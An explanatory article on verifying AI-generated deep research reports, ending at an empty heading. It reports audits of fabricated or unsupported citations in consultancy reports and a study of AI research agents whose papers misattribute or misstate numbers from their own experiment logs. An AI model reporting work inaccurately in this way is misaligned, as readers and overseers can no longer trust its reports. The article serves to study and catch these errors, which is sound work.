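# Checking AI-generated research reports: close reading, outside sources and checking tools

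## AI research reports and the ways people check them

An AI research report is a long document with citations that an AI system writes after searching for sources and combining what it finds. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and others offer this feature, usually under the name "deep research". People use it for market analyses, literature reviews, background checks on companies and similar work. A user types in a question and some minutes later receives a report with headings, tables and references. The user, or someone who reads the report later, then has to decide how much of it to believe.

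People can check an AI-generated research report by reading it carefully and judging what is on the page, or by looking things up in other sources. Both methods take time, and they catch different mistakes.

### From question to report

Most of these systems now run the same loop, which the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) sums up as "plan, retrieve, read, update, and synthesize". Suppose a user asks whether free school breakfasts reduce absence. The system first splits the question into smaller ones about countries, age groups and how researchers measured absence. ChatGPT shows the user this plan and lets them change it before the work starts, according to OpenAI's help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*.

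Then the searching begins. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) gives a formal description in which the system has just three actions: search the web, fetch a page, or stop. A search returns titles, addresses and short snippets. A fetch returns the content of one page. The fetched pages pile up in an evidence pool, *D*, and the system searches again in the light of what it has read. When it stops, a language model writes the report *r* from the question *q* and the pool:

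*r* = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*q*, *D*)

The small θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The report can therefore draw on what the model learned in training as well as on the contents of the pool. A sentence may not come from any fetched page, and readers can't tell this from its wording.

Some systems divide the work among several agents. In *Anthropic*, a blog post on how that company built its research tool, Willison (2025) quotes the company's engineers describing a lead agent that plans the work and creates other agents, which search in parallel and condense their findings for the lead. The system diagram in The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* also has subagents for citation, separate from the ones that search. This separation could allow a correctly formatted reference to appear beside a sentence it does not support.

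Each step can introduce errors. The plan can miss half the question, the search can bring up weak sources, and the model can drop a qualification as it reads. Synthesis is the hardest step to check, because the model may combine three papers into a conclusion that appears in none of them.

### Why polish is weak evidence

Tidy tables and full references take a person some work, so a reader can treat them as a weak sign that the writer was careful. This doesn't hold for an AI system that produces equally polished tables and charts even when the numbers in them are wrong. Google's product announcement *Deep Research Max* lists charts and infographics among the things its agent can now generate by itself.

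The usual ways of scoring these systems have not helped. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) object that AI-written literature surveys are still evaluated mainly by asking another AI model to rate their coverage, structure and fluency, and by counting references. They argue that such scores reward a document for looking like a survey without showing whether any given sentence follows from its source. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for expert-level reports, therefore grades structure and style on the whole document, and separately grades the use of evidence by checking claims one at a time against outside pages.

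Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can You Tell Me?* that fluent, authoritative answers discourage people from verifying anything. The companies also tell users to check. OpenAI's training page *Deep research* (2025) advises them to "validate before relying" and adds that citations help a reader trace a claim, but somebody should still review the underlying sources.

### What counts as a claim

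A claim is one checkable statement in a report, usually a sentence. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) treats each sentence, word for word, as one claim, and if any part of it is contradicted or inconclusive, so is the whole sentence. Han and colleagues instead break the text into smaller "atomic" claims, so one sentence can contain several. The same report can therefore have a much higher error rate per sentence than per atomic claim.

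A claim also has to be checked in context. A reader can't check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who he was and what time the sentence refers to. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and has checkers work out a sentence's full meaning in context before judging it. Huang and colleagues supply the whole report along with each sentence for the same reason.

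### One sentence, four ways to check it

Close reading means judging a text only by its own logic, numbers, consistency and wording. Researchers who study fact-checkers call this vertical reading. Outside checking means consulting anything beyond the report, and it takes three forms. A source check means consulting third parties to find out who is behind a source and whether it is trustworthy. A claim search means looking for independent evidence on whether the claim is true. A citation check means opening the cited source to see whether it exists and supports the claim.

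Take an invented sentence from an invented report:

> School breakfast programmes cut pupil absence by 40 per cent in 12 countries (Marlow Institute, 2023).

The Marlow Institute is invented too, and so is everything a reviewer finds out about it below.

**Close reading.** A careful reader can check much of this sentence without consulting other sources. "Cut" implies causation, so the reader looks for how the institute compared schools with and without breakfasts. "By 40 per cent" needs a baseline. If pupils used to miss 10 per cent of school days, a 40 per cent fall leaves 6 per cent, while a fall of 40 percentage points is impossible. If a table later in the report gives absence as 10 per cent before the programmes and 8 per cent after, the fall is 20 per cent, so either the sentence or the table is wrong. Close reading can't reveal that the institute studied 8 countries rather than the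 number reported, because the sentence makes sense with either number.

In a **source check**, the reviewer searches for the institute's name and reads what other people have written about it. A newspaper article reveals that a cereal manufacturer pays for most of the institute's work. The 40 per cent figure might still be right, but the reviewer now wants a second source before repeating it. This check is more pressing with automated search, because a poor page can still rank high. Anthropic's testers noticed that early versions of its agents chose content farms, which mass-produce pages to attract search traffic, over academic papers and other authoritative sources that ranked lower. The company then added hints about source quality to the agents' instructions, as Willison reports.

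In a **claim search**, the reviewer sets the Marlow Institute aside and looks for the best evidence on breakfasts and absence. If they find a review of randomised trials that puts the fall nearer 5 per cent, the claim is in serious doubt, whatever the institute wrote. This is often the slowest check, since the reviewer has to find and weigh evidence. The answer may be that nobody knows, and Huang and colleagues allow for this by including the label "inconclusive" alongside "supported" and "contradictory".

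**Citation check.** The reviewer opens the institute's publication. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) divides this check into three questions: whether the link works, whether the page is relevant, and whether it supports the specific facts. The Marlow citation passes the first two, since the link works and the document is about school breakfasts. It fails the third because page 14 gives the 40 per cent fall for 8 countries, which is not the number in the claim. A reviewer who checked only the link and the topic would have missed this. The error is modelled on a worked example in *SEVA* (2026), a paper on automated checking, where a claim mentions 500 participants from 12 countries and its source has 500 volunteers from 8 nations. The correct label for that claim is "Not Attributable", even though the number of participants matches.

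The three outside checks correspond to SIFT, a routine that some teachers use for web pages: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. Bink and colleagues describe it as a step-by-step version of lateral reading, fact-checkers' habit of immediately leaving an unfamiliar page to learn about it elsewhere. Lateral reading mainly checks the source, so even someone very good at it can miss a wrong number, such as a 12 that should have been 8.

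### True and supported are different things

The Marlow sentence could be true but have a citation that doesn't support it. This would happen if breakfasts do cut absence by 40 per cent in 12 countries, and several good trials show it, but the cited document is about school lunches. The sentence could also pass a citation check and still be false, if the document contains it word for word but the institute miscalculated the figure.

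Which failure is worse depends on the reader's purpose. An official deciding whether to pay for breakfasts should worry far more about the second, while the first would embarrass a scholar who copied the reference into an article.

Ding and colleagues call the two questions factuality (is the claim true?) and attribution (does the cited evidence entail it?). Rashkin and colleagues had given an exact test for attribution in 2021. A statement *s* is attributable to a source passage *P* if an ordinary reader would agree to "According to *P*, *s*", even if the reader has to do some reasoning to get from one to the other. In their example, the passage gives George Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. This supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, though the passage never mentions his age. The test deliberately doesn't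 check whether the statement is true, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to be measured separately.

Huang and colleagues think each claim in a research report should be checked against the wider literature, not just the source it cites. A cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so a report can quote it faithfully and still mislead. This makes every verdict harder to reach, because the checker has to consider a whole field of research instead of one page.

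Studies in this area use terms inconsistently. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) uses "factuality" to mean agreement between a claim and its own cited source, which is attribution. Han and colleagues also have a score called "Claim Factuality", which their system assigns by consulting the pages the report itself cites. *CompareDR* (2026) is more careful. Its checking instructions require separate verdicts on each claim's original citation and on the fact itself. Under those instructions, failing to obtain a source does not count as contradicting the claim. A dead link on the Marlow sentence, for example, would not affect whether the sentence is true. When a study reports that some share of claims is "accurate", the figure may therefore measure either truth or support, and readers can only tell which from the study's method.

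Many claims have no citation of their own. Han and colleagues distinguish uncited claims that are supported elsewhere in the report from claims with no identifiable support, and trace the first kind back to the earlier sentences they depend on. A human reviewer can do the same, though it takes patience. If no earlier sentence leads to a citation, a claim search is the only way to test the claim against outside sources. Omissions are even harder to check. As Ding and colleagues point out, a score that works claim by claim can't account for a claim the report leaves out. If the Marlow report never mentions that the breakfasts also cost more than every alternative, all its sentences can pass and the reader can still be misled.

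### Measuring the reviewer

The catch rate is the share of the errors in the checked material that a reviewer finds. Researchers often measure it with planted errors, which are known mistakes they put into a text beforehand so that they know how many there are. A reviewer who finds four out of ten planted errors has a catch rate of 40 per cent. A false alarm is a sound claim that a reviewer or a tool marks as wrong.

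A reviewer can catch every error by rejecting every sentence, so catch rate alone doesn't measure discernment, which is how well a person tells true items from false ones. Many reviewers now work with an AI checker, a system that looks up evidence for a claim and returns a verdict, reasons or both. Overreliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, for instance accepting the Marlow sentence because the checker wrongly marked it "supported".

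### The arithmetic of volume

Checking a single report is manageable, but checking a queue of them is difficult. The figures in the next two paragraphs are round numbers chosen to illustrate this, except where a source is cited.

If a report contains 200 claims and an outside check takes five minutes per claim, checking the whole report takes 16 hours and 40 minutes. The figure of 200 is a modest guess. The hand-labelled paragraphs in Han and colleagues' data average about seven claims each, so thirty such paragraphs would contain that many. If ten such reports arrive each week, checking every claim takes about 167 hours, the full working week of more than four people. A reviewer who can spare ten hours can check 120 of the 2,000 claims, or 6 per cent.

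Five minutes per claim is also an optimistic estimate. Huang and colleagues note that checking a single claim in a technical report can take hours. If ten of the 200 claims take two hours each and the rest take five minutes, checking one report takes almost 36 hours instead of just under 17.

Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, the developer documentation for its system, estimates that a typical task takes about 80 searches and costs one to three dollars, and that most tasks finish within 20 minutes. The 1,000 minutes of checking above is 50 times as long, and a user can start the next report while the first is still running. Close reading is quicker than looking everything up, but at an illustrative half-minute per claim, all ten reports would still take just under 17 hours, and the reviewer has only ten. Close reading would also leave the 12 countries in the text.

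## What audits find wrong in AI research reports

Evidence about errors in AI-generated research comes from published documents that outsiders have examined, and from audits in which researchers give many systems the same questions and check the answers. The published cases give more detail about how people found the errors. One of the best documented is a report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government in 2025 with some help from AI.

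### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an automated system for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth nearly A$440,000, according to the news site DigiconAsia. Deloitte's final report, delivered on 4 July 2025, had more than 140 footnotes.

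An official did check footnotes before that. The department (DEWR) later released its emails under freedom of information law, including one from 1 July with twelve corrections for Deloitte to make. Nine were for broken links, six of them caused by a stray space in the web address, and three were for page numbers. This check could not have found the worst errors, because the invented works were books and journal articles that Deloitte had cited without links.

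After the report was published, Chris Rudge, a welfare researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to colleagues, according to Accounting Times, which also reports that Paul Karp of the *Australian Financial Review* broke the story. Six footnotes, each with its own page numbers, cited a 2021 book on administrative justice in the welfare state attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Crawford confirmed that the book doesn't exist, according to the press enquiry that DEWR forwarded to Deloitte on 22 August. Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles and a real book on the rule of law, published in 2017, so the invention was plausible. Knowing the field helped Rudge, but anyone who searched the publisher's catalogue for the title could have become suspicious.

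A second enquiry, about a court case, followed five days later. Deloitte had quoted two sentences by "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders. The judge's name is Davies, the orders have no paragraph 25 or 26, and the quotation appears nowhere in them. Deloitte's case citation belongs to an unrelated migration case. Someone who knows the judge could spot the misspelt name in the report itself, but a reviewer had to open the orders to find the other errors.

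One complaint was harder to settle because it concerned whether a source supported the claim it was cited for. Deloitte had cited a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support building the software from separate modules. The press enquiry included the objection that Carney argues against "excessive restricted conditionality". Deloitte corrected the title but called the supposed conflict "largely academic in nature and in our view misguided", arguing that a modular system would leave more room for individual cases.

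In its first corrections, Deloitte replaced the invented book in all six footnotes with one real chapter that Crawford had co-written, although the original footnotes pointed to different pages on different subjects. If someone finds a source after a sentence is written, a reviewer still has to check whether the source supports it.

DEWR then checked the references one at a time and marked each "Accurate" or "Review required". The resulting spreadsheet shows how uneven manual checking can be. Five footnotes in the final report give the wrong number for the same Ombudsman's report (3 instead of 2), and the department flagged the mistake in three of them but passed the other two. It also marked as "Accurate" a footnote whose web address ends with three copies of the department's own domain name, each followed by "+2". This looks like text left over from a chatbot's list of sources, and a close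 reader could have spotted it without opening the link. The spreadsheet's notes cover whether a work exists and whether its title, date and authors are right, but not whether it supports the claim.

Deloitte told Australia's finance department that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise the court case, and that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code. It complained that nobody had told it AI caused the errors, and demanded back the last instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund and sent a corrected version on 26 September. It maintained that its findings and recommendations hadn't changed. The notice on DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) lists only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", though Deloitte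 had also revised its summary of the court case.

### Later cases

Two months later, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described a second Deloitte document, a healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited several fake studies under real researchers' names. Governments have made the same mistake. South Africa published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026, after Cabinet had approved it, and withdrew it sixteen days later. The news outlet News24 had found that several academic journals cited in the draft were "completely fictitious", according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The minister responsible, Solly Malatsi, said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the draft, in a statement carried by SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The title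 of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, comes from Malatsi's later explanation.

At least six of the policy's 67 academic citations were fabricated, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. Most of the bibliography may have been real, so a reader who checked only two or three references could easily have found nothing wrong.

The Next Web's article is mainly about a report on customer service and AI agents that the consulting firm KPMG published in October 2025. KPMG withdrew the report after UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that its claims about them were wrong. These organisations could spot the errors without consulting any sources because they knew which AI systems they used.

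GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* checked all 45 citations in the same report. GPTZero sells a tool for finding invented references, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but it published a verdict for each citation and a likely source where it could find one. Only five citations pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 had a garbled title or other fake details, but GPTZero could still work out the real source. The last 12 were too vague or flawed to match with confidence.

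GPTZero then judged whether the 33 sources it had identified supported KPMG's claims. Twelve did, seven did in part and fourteen did not. Putting its two tables together gives a less expected result:

| Citation | Supports the claim | Supports it in part | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Garbled, but source identified (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Two of the five accurate citations led to a source that didn't support the claim, while eleven of the garbled references led to a page that did. Five accurate citations are too few to show a trend, but a reviewer who only checked titles would have accepted those two and rejected those eleven. In one case where the source didn't support the claim, KPMG cited a page about the telecoms company KPN as evidence of AI agents, but the "agents" on that page are people. In another, it cited a Japanese railway company's 2019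 press release, which doesn't mention AI. KPMG's reference list gives the date, so a close reader who knew when AI agents came onto the market could have questioned that citation.

In the most recent of these cases, reported in November 2026, Accenture was accused of publishing research containing AI hallucinations, with as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026).

Invented sources are the easiest error to prove to a newspaper, so their prominence here doesn't show that they are the main problem. Nobody knows how many faulty reports have gone unnoticed. To measure an error rate, someone has to choose a set of reports before knowing what is wrong with them, and then check them.

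### How often citations fail

*DeepTRACE* (2025) audited AI search engines and deep research systems. The systems' citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 per cent, and many of their statements had no support in the listed sources. The systems also tended to give one-sided answers to debate questions. Checking citations would not reveal this, because every sentence in a one-sided answer can have a sound source.

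*Cited but Not Verified*, published in May 2026 by researchers at PricewaterhouseCoopers, separately scores whether citation links work, whether the cited pages are relevant and whether they support the report's claims. The researchers gave 130 research questions to 14 models, each working as a research agent with web search. A program then split every report into sentences, matched them to their citations, fetched the cited pages and tested the links. An AI model judged relevance and support, and people reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts on support to calibrate it.

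These are the scores for six of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

At these rates, if GPT-5.4 makes 100 cited claims, all 100 links work, about 94 lead to a page on the right topic, and the linked pages support about 48 of the claims. A reviewer who clicks every link and glances at the page will reject about 6 claims and accept 94. Assuming that the 6 off-topic pages don't support their claims, about 46 of the accepted claims are unsupported. The reviewer has caught about 6 of the 52 unsupported claims, or 12 per cent.

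Some of the scoring rules probably make the models look worse than they are. The judge gives the same score, zero, to a claim that the source contradicts, a claim that the source doesn't mention and a claim that the judge is unsure about. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it was meant only for the last one. Still, the rules would have to produce many unfair failures to account for the 46-point gap between relevance and support.

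The researchers also tested whether more searching helps. They let GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 make from 2 to 150 tool calls, meaning searches and other uses of outside tools. As the number of calls rose, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92 per cent throughout. The researchers suggest that a model with more material to combine is more likely to mix up which source each fact came from. A test of two models can't establish a general rule, but it is evidence against treating a long search as a sign of reliability.

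OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, so these percentages describe superseded systems. *DeepTRACE* is older still. *CompareDR*, from November 2026, is more current and covers 360 reports from nine systems, including ChatGPT's deep research feature running on GPT-6. However, it scores report quality from 0 to 100, with evidence making up 30 per cent of the total, and its evaluator looks up only claims that could affect a judgement. Its scores therefore can't be converted into a share of failed citations. The 2026 percentages may be too high or too low for a report from a current system.

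### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication*, an October 2026 study by Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, does include newer models, but it examines scientific papers by AI agents that had written code, run experiments and reported the results. The papers came from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each tackled fifteen open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity, and commentators tended to call such failures fabrication. Alfaqeeh and colleagues asked whether the agents had really invented their numbers. They could check because the benchmark's makers had released the agents' working files, including the experiment results.

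The judge's records suggest that outright cheating was rare. The judge found that the paper did not match the code in 52 per cent of cases, that numbers could not be traced to recorded results in 38 per cent, and that results had been typed directly into the code in 1 per cent. In typical failures, one paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, and another claimed ten repeat runs when the agent had done nine.

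The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. After they removed settings and other numbers that weren't results, 211 remained. They could trace 158 of these to the right result, and the other 53 were unsupported. Of the unsupported numbers, 47 were misattributed, meaning that they appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other 6 were missing from the files, though some may have come from legitimate calculations that the agent never saved. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that were easy to trace. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 81 per cent of unsupported numbers were misattributed.

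A small invented example shows why this matters for checking. Suppose an agent compares an old and a new method of predicting which pupils will miss school, and saves these results:

| Method | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Old | mean accuracy | 0.814 |
| New | mean accuracy | 0.786 |
| New | standard deviation | 0.031 |
| New | best single run | 0.829 |

The agent's paper then has the sentence "The new method reached an accuracy of 0.814." That number is the old method's accuracy. The new method's accuracy was 0.786, which is lower, so the error reverses the paper's conclusion. A reviewer who searches the files for 0.814 will find it and miss the error.

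The study found real cases like this. One agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method when the number came from the baseline, the simpler method that the proposed one was supposed to beat. Others reported a standard deviation as a mean, or one run's result as the average of three. A paper on quantum computing reported a "multiplier" of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step of the program had taken to run.

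Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the obvious check, looking for a reported value anywhere in the agent's files, performs badly. It accepted 208 of the 211 numbers, including 50 of the 53 that were unsupported. In the two parts of the sample that they analysed separately, it accepted 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers. An agent's files can hold thousands of numbers, so almost any value will turn up somewhere. When the researchers deliberately made numbers slightly wrong, 88 per cent of the altered values still matched something in the files.

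Their alternative is a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the words that label it in the files. If *C* is the set of important words near the number in the paper, and *E* is the set of words in the label, the score is

*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|)

The top line counts the words that the two sets share, and the bottom line lowers the score when many of their words don't match. The program certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and beats the scores of up to ten nearby decoy values, such as 0.812 and 0.816 for 0.814. One paper reported 0.1000 as the result of an experiment. This value matched 24 entries in the files, but the best match was a setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify the number.

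The method can still fail when labels are similar. In the invented example, *C* is {new, method, reached, accuracy} and *E* is {old, method, mean, accuracy}. They share two of six distinct words, so the score is 2 / √(6 × 4), or 0.41. None of the decoys matches anything in the table, so the program would certify the false claim, even though a person who looked at the row would see the word "old".

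Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 were traceable, so its approval is informative. Its refusals are much less informative, because it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers and most of the rest were traceable too. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model given the same evidence, recognised far more of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, while the program accepted 7.

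People also found the task difficult. One of the researchers relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, and only 75 per cent of the new labels matched the old ones. Every change was from a more favourable label to "wrong source". However, two labellers agreed on 94 per cent of a later set, after the first had corrected four labels that broke the written rules.

The program certified 76 per cent of the numbers in papers by OpenAI's astra-6 and 63 per cent in those by the same company's sol-5.6, but only 8 to 17 per cent in those by the other seven agents, which included Claude Opus 5.5. The judge had nevertheless rated Opus 5.5 almost as highly as sol-5.6. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect this is because the judge looked at only a few headline numbers in each paper, and Opus 5.5 mostly got those right. A human reviewer who checks only the figures in the summary could be misled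 in the same way.

The choice of AI judge also affects the results. The researchers had a second AI judge regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed 6. Both judges ranked the companies' agents in the same order. These results are a reason to trust the comparisons in such audits more than the exact percentages, including in *Cited but Not Verified*, which also used an AI judge.

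The evidence behind these papers is a folder of results, while AI research reports rely on web pages. Nobody has shown that four out of five unsupported numbers in an ordinary deep research report are misattributed. But a quick search has the same weakness in both cases. If the Marlow Institute's document on school breakfasts covers 8 countries and also mentions 12 schools, a reviewer checking a claim of 12 countries will get a match for "12" and has to read what the number refers to.

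### Seven kinds of error

The audits give little information about how common each kind of error is. A single failing score in *Cited but Not Verified* can mean that the cited page contradicts the claim, that the page doesn't mention it, or that the model left out a condition. These are different problems for a reviewer because each shows up in a different place. Close reading is best suited to finding faulty inference, but even then the crucial step may depend on how the original researchers did their study. The breakfast examples in the table are invented.

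| Error | Example | What the reviewer has to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Deloitte's six footnotes to a book that Crawford never wrote | A library or publisher's catalogue, the journal's contents page, or a reply from the supposed author |
| Real source that does not support the claim | KPMG's source on AI "agents" who are people | The passage in the source that should support the claim, read next to the claim itself |
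| Misattributed number | A running time of 1.57 seconds reported as a multiplier of 1.57 | The row, column, unit, date and group that the number belongs to in the source, or the experimental run that produced it |
| Weak source | A breakfast study from an institute that a cereal manufacturer pays for | What other people have written about the publisher, its funding and its record |
| Faulty inference | Absence is lower in schools that serve breakfast, so breakfast must be the cause | The steps of the argument in the report, and the design of the original study if the report doesn't describe it |
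| Dropped qualifier | A fall in absence among pupils who ate breakfast every day, reported for all pupils | The sentences around the cited finding, along with the source's methods and limitations |
| Omission | A report that recommends breakfasts and leaves out the trials that found no effect | Other research on the same question, which the reviewer has to search for without using the report's own sources as a guide |

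## How many errors expert readers catch in research manuscripts

Peer review provides the best measurements of how many errors people catch when they read a long research text closely. Specialists read a manuscript and advise a journal's editor whether to publish it. Since the 1990s, medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers report. The average reviewer catches between a quarter and a third of the serious errors.

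Reviewers can look things up, so these experiments don't perfectly isolate close reading. But most of the planted errors were weaknesses in a study's methods or conclusions, and a reader can find many of those using only the manuscript.

### Planted errors in medical papers

In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues reported an experiment at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They sent reviewers a paper containing eight errors, and 221 people (53 per cent) returned a report. On average, reviewers commented on two of the errors. A few commented on four or five, and many found none. The experiment mainly tested whether reviewers do better when editors hide the authors' names or when reviewers have to sign their reports. Neither made any difference to the number of errors found, with group averages ranging from 1.7 to 2.1.

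William Baxt and colleagues tested reviewers in the same year with an entirely fictitious manuscript. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68 per cent of the reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions, an error they could have found from the manuscript alone. Callaham, also using a fictitious manuscript, found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws as those rated poorly. How often reviewers recommended acceptance was a poor guide to how many flaws they could find.

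A later and larger experiment at the *BMJ* also tested training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published reports of randomised trials, disguised them, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 reviewers took part, and between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a training package to work through at home, and a third had no training. These are the average numbers of major errors they caught, out of nine:

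| Group | First paper, before training | Second paper, two to three months after training | Third paper, about six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | about 2.6 | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Training package | about 2.6 | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | about 2.6 | 2.96 | 3.18 |

Reviewers caught 29 per cent of the errors in the first paper. On the second, trained reviewers caught about 34 per cent and untrained reviewers 24 per cent, partly because the untrained group did worse than on the first paper. The untrained group had recovered by the third paper, and the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for earlier performance and multiple comparisons. The day-long workshop therefore helped reviewers catch less than one extra error out of nine, and the benefit may not have lasted, although most attendees had expected it to improve their reviews.

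Whether reviewers caught an error depended more on the kind of error than on their training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, report that reviewers most often found biased randomisation, meaning that something other than chance influenced which patients received which treatment. They were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context. Arthur, in *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, found a similar pattern in a small preliminary study of 12 articles. The journal's reviewers dealt well with errors in the study itself, but much less well with errors in the beliefs underlying it, probably because a reader needs knowledge from outside the manuscript to notice that its starting assumptions are wrong.

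Some reviewers in the training trial searched for the topic, found the original article and realised where the test paper had come from. A few then assumed that the paper must be good because a journal had already published it. Others guessed that somebody had tampered with it and read it more carefully.

These counts may understate what reviewers notice. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, says she reviewed the *BMJ*'s paper with eight errors without knowing it was a test (Greenhalgh and Wells, letters to *Times Higher Education*). She named three fatal flaws, offered to look for more and never heard back. She argues that many reviewers would do the same, because three fatal flaws are enough to reject a paper. Schroter and colleagues also accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped early.

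Early stopping can't explain the whole result, though. A reviewer who stops because a paper is beyond rescue will recommend rejection, and roughly a third of the reviewers didn't recommend rejecting the first test paper. Across the three papers, reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40 per cent of them mentioned the biased randomisation, compared with more than 60 per cent of those who recommended rejection. The two tasks also differ in that an editor can reject a paper for three flaws, while someone who wants to use an AI research report has to find the other five as well.

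Reviewers also read less critically when a study has a positive result. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes an experiment in which 210 reviewers read one of two versions of a trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the identical methods higher in the positive version. Readers may be just as lenient with an AI research report that reaches the conclusion they hoped for.

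Journals partly make up for low catch rates by using more than one reviewer. If each reviewer independently catches 29 per cent of the errors, three of them together will catch

1 − 0.71³ = 0.64

or 64 per cent. This is optimistic, because it assumes that every error is equally easy to find. If all three reviewers notice the biased randomisation and none of them questions the study's background, the second and third reviews add nothing.

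### What a reader can see without searching

Close reading can find errors that a search may never reveal. If two tables in a new report contradict each other, no other page is likely to mention it, because nobody else has analysed that report. The same is true of wrong arithmetic, a method that can't answer the question, and a conclusion that goes further than the data supports. AI research reports are especially prone to this last error because they combine so many sources, and the conclusion can be wrong even if every citation passes a check.

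Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, examined a study of stem cell treatment for chronic heart failure, with 191 treated patients and 200 controls. One table put the share of controls with a particular narrowed artery at 18.1 per cent. A reader can work out that this figure is impossible, because 36 of 200 patients would be 18.0 per cent and 37 would be 18.5 per cent.

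The figure may be correct. If one patient's data were missing, the calculation would be 36 out of 199, which rounds to 18.1 per cent. Cole and colleagues mention this sort of innocent explanation. But the paper reporting the figure should then have mentioned the missing patient, so the reader has found either a wrong number or an omission.

A second table reported how much oxygen the control patients used. The average was 1,546 millilitres a minute at the start and 1,539 later, a fall of 7, but the table gave the change as −29.3. If the same *n* patients are measured twice, with *a* as a patient's first value and *b* as the second, then

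(1/*n*) Σ(*b* − *a*) = mean(*b*) − mean(*a*)

The average change should equal the change in the averages if the columns cover the same patients. The reported −29.3 does not, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong unless the columns cover different patients, perhaps because some had died or dropped out. A single subtraction is enough for the reader to know not to rely on that row, though not to tell which number is wrong.

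Close reading can also expose an overstated conclusion. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine learning paper about generating 3D city scenes from written instructions. Its writers concluded that one component contributed most to image quality. They had also removed components one at a time and scored the resulting images, with lower scores being better. Removing the favoured component raised the score by 4.49, while removing a different one, which improved the textures, raised it by 15.38. The table contradicts the conclusion, and a reader can see this by comparing the two numbers, without knowing much about image generation.

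FactReview, a system that Yue and colleagues built to check research papers, found 76.4 per cent of the known problems in 300 papers. When the researchers switched off its literature check, it still found 61.8 per cent, although this 14.6-point drop was the largest from removing any single check. Most of the papers had no code to inspect, so the system must have found many of these problems in the manuscripts. This gives some idea of how many problems a checker can find without consulting other literature, but the proportion could be quite different for AI research reports, which depend much more on other people's findings.

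### Why readers miss what is on the page

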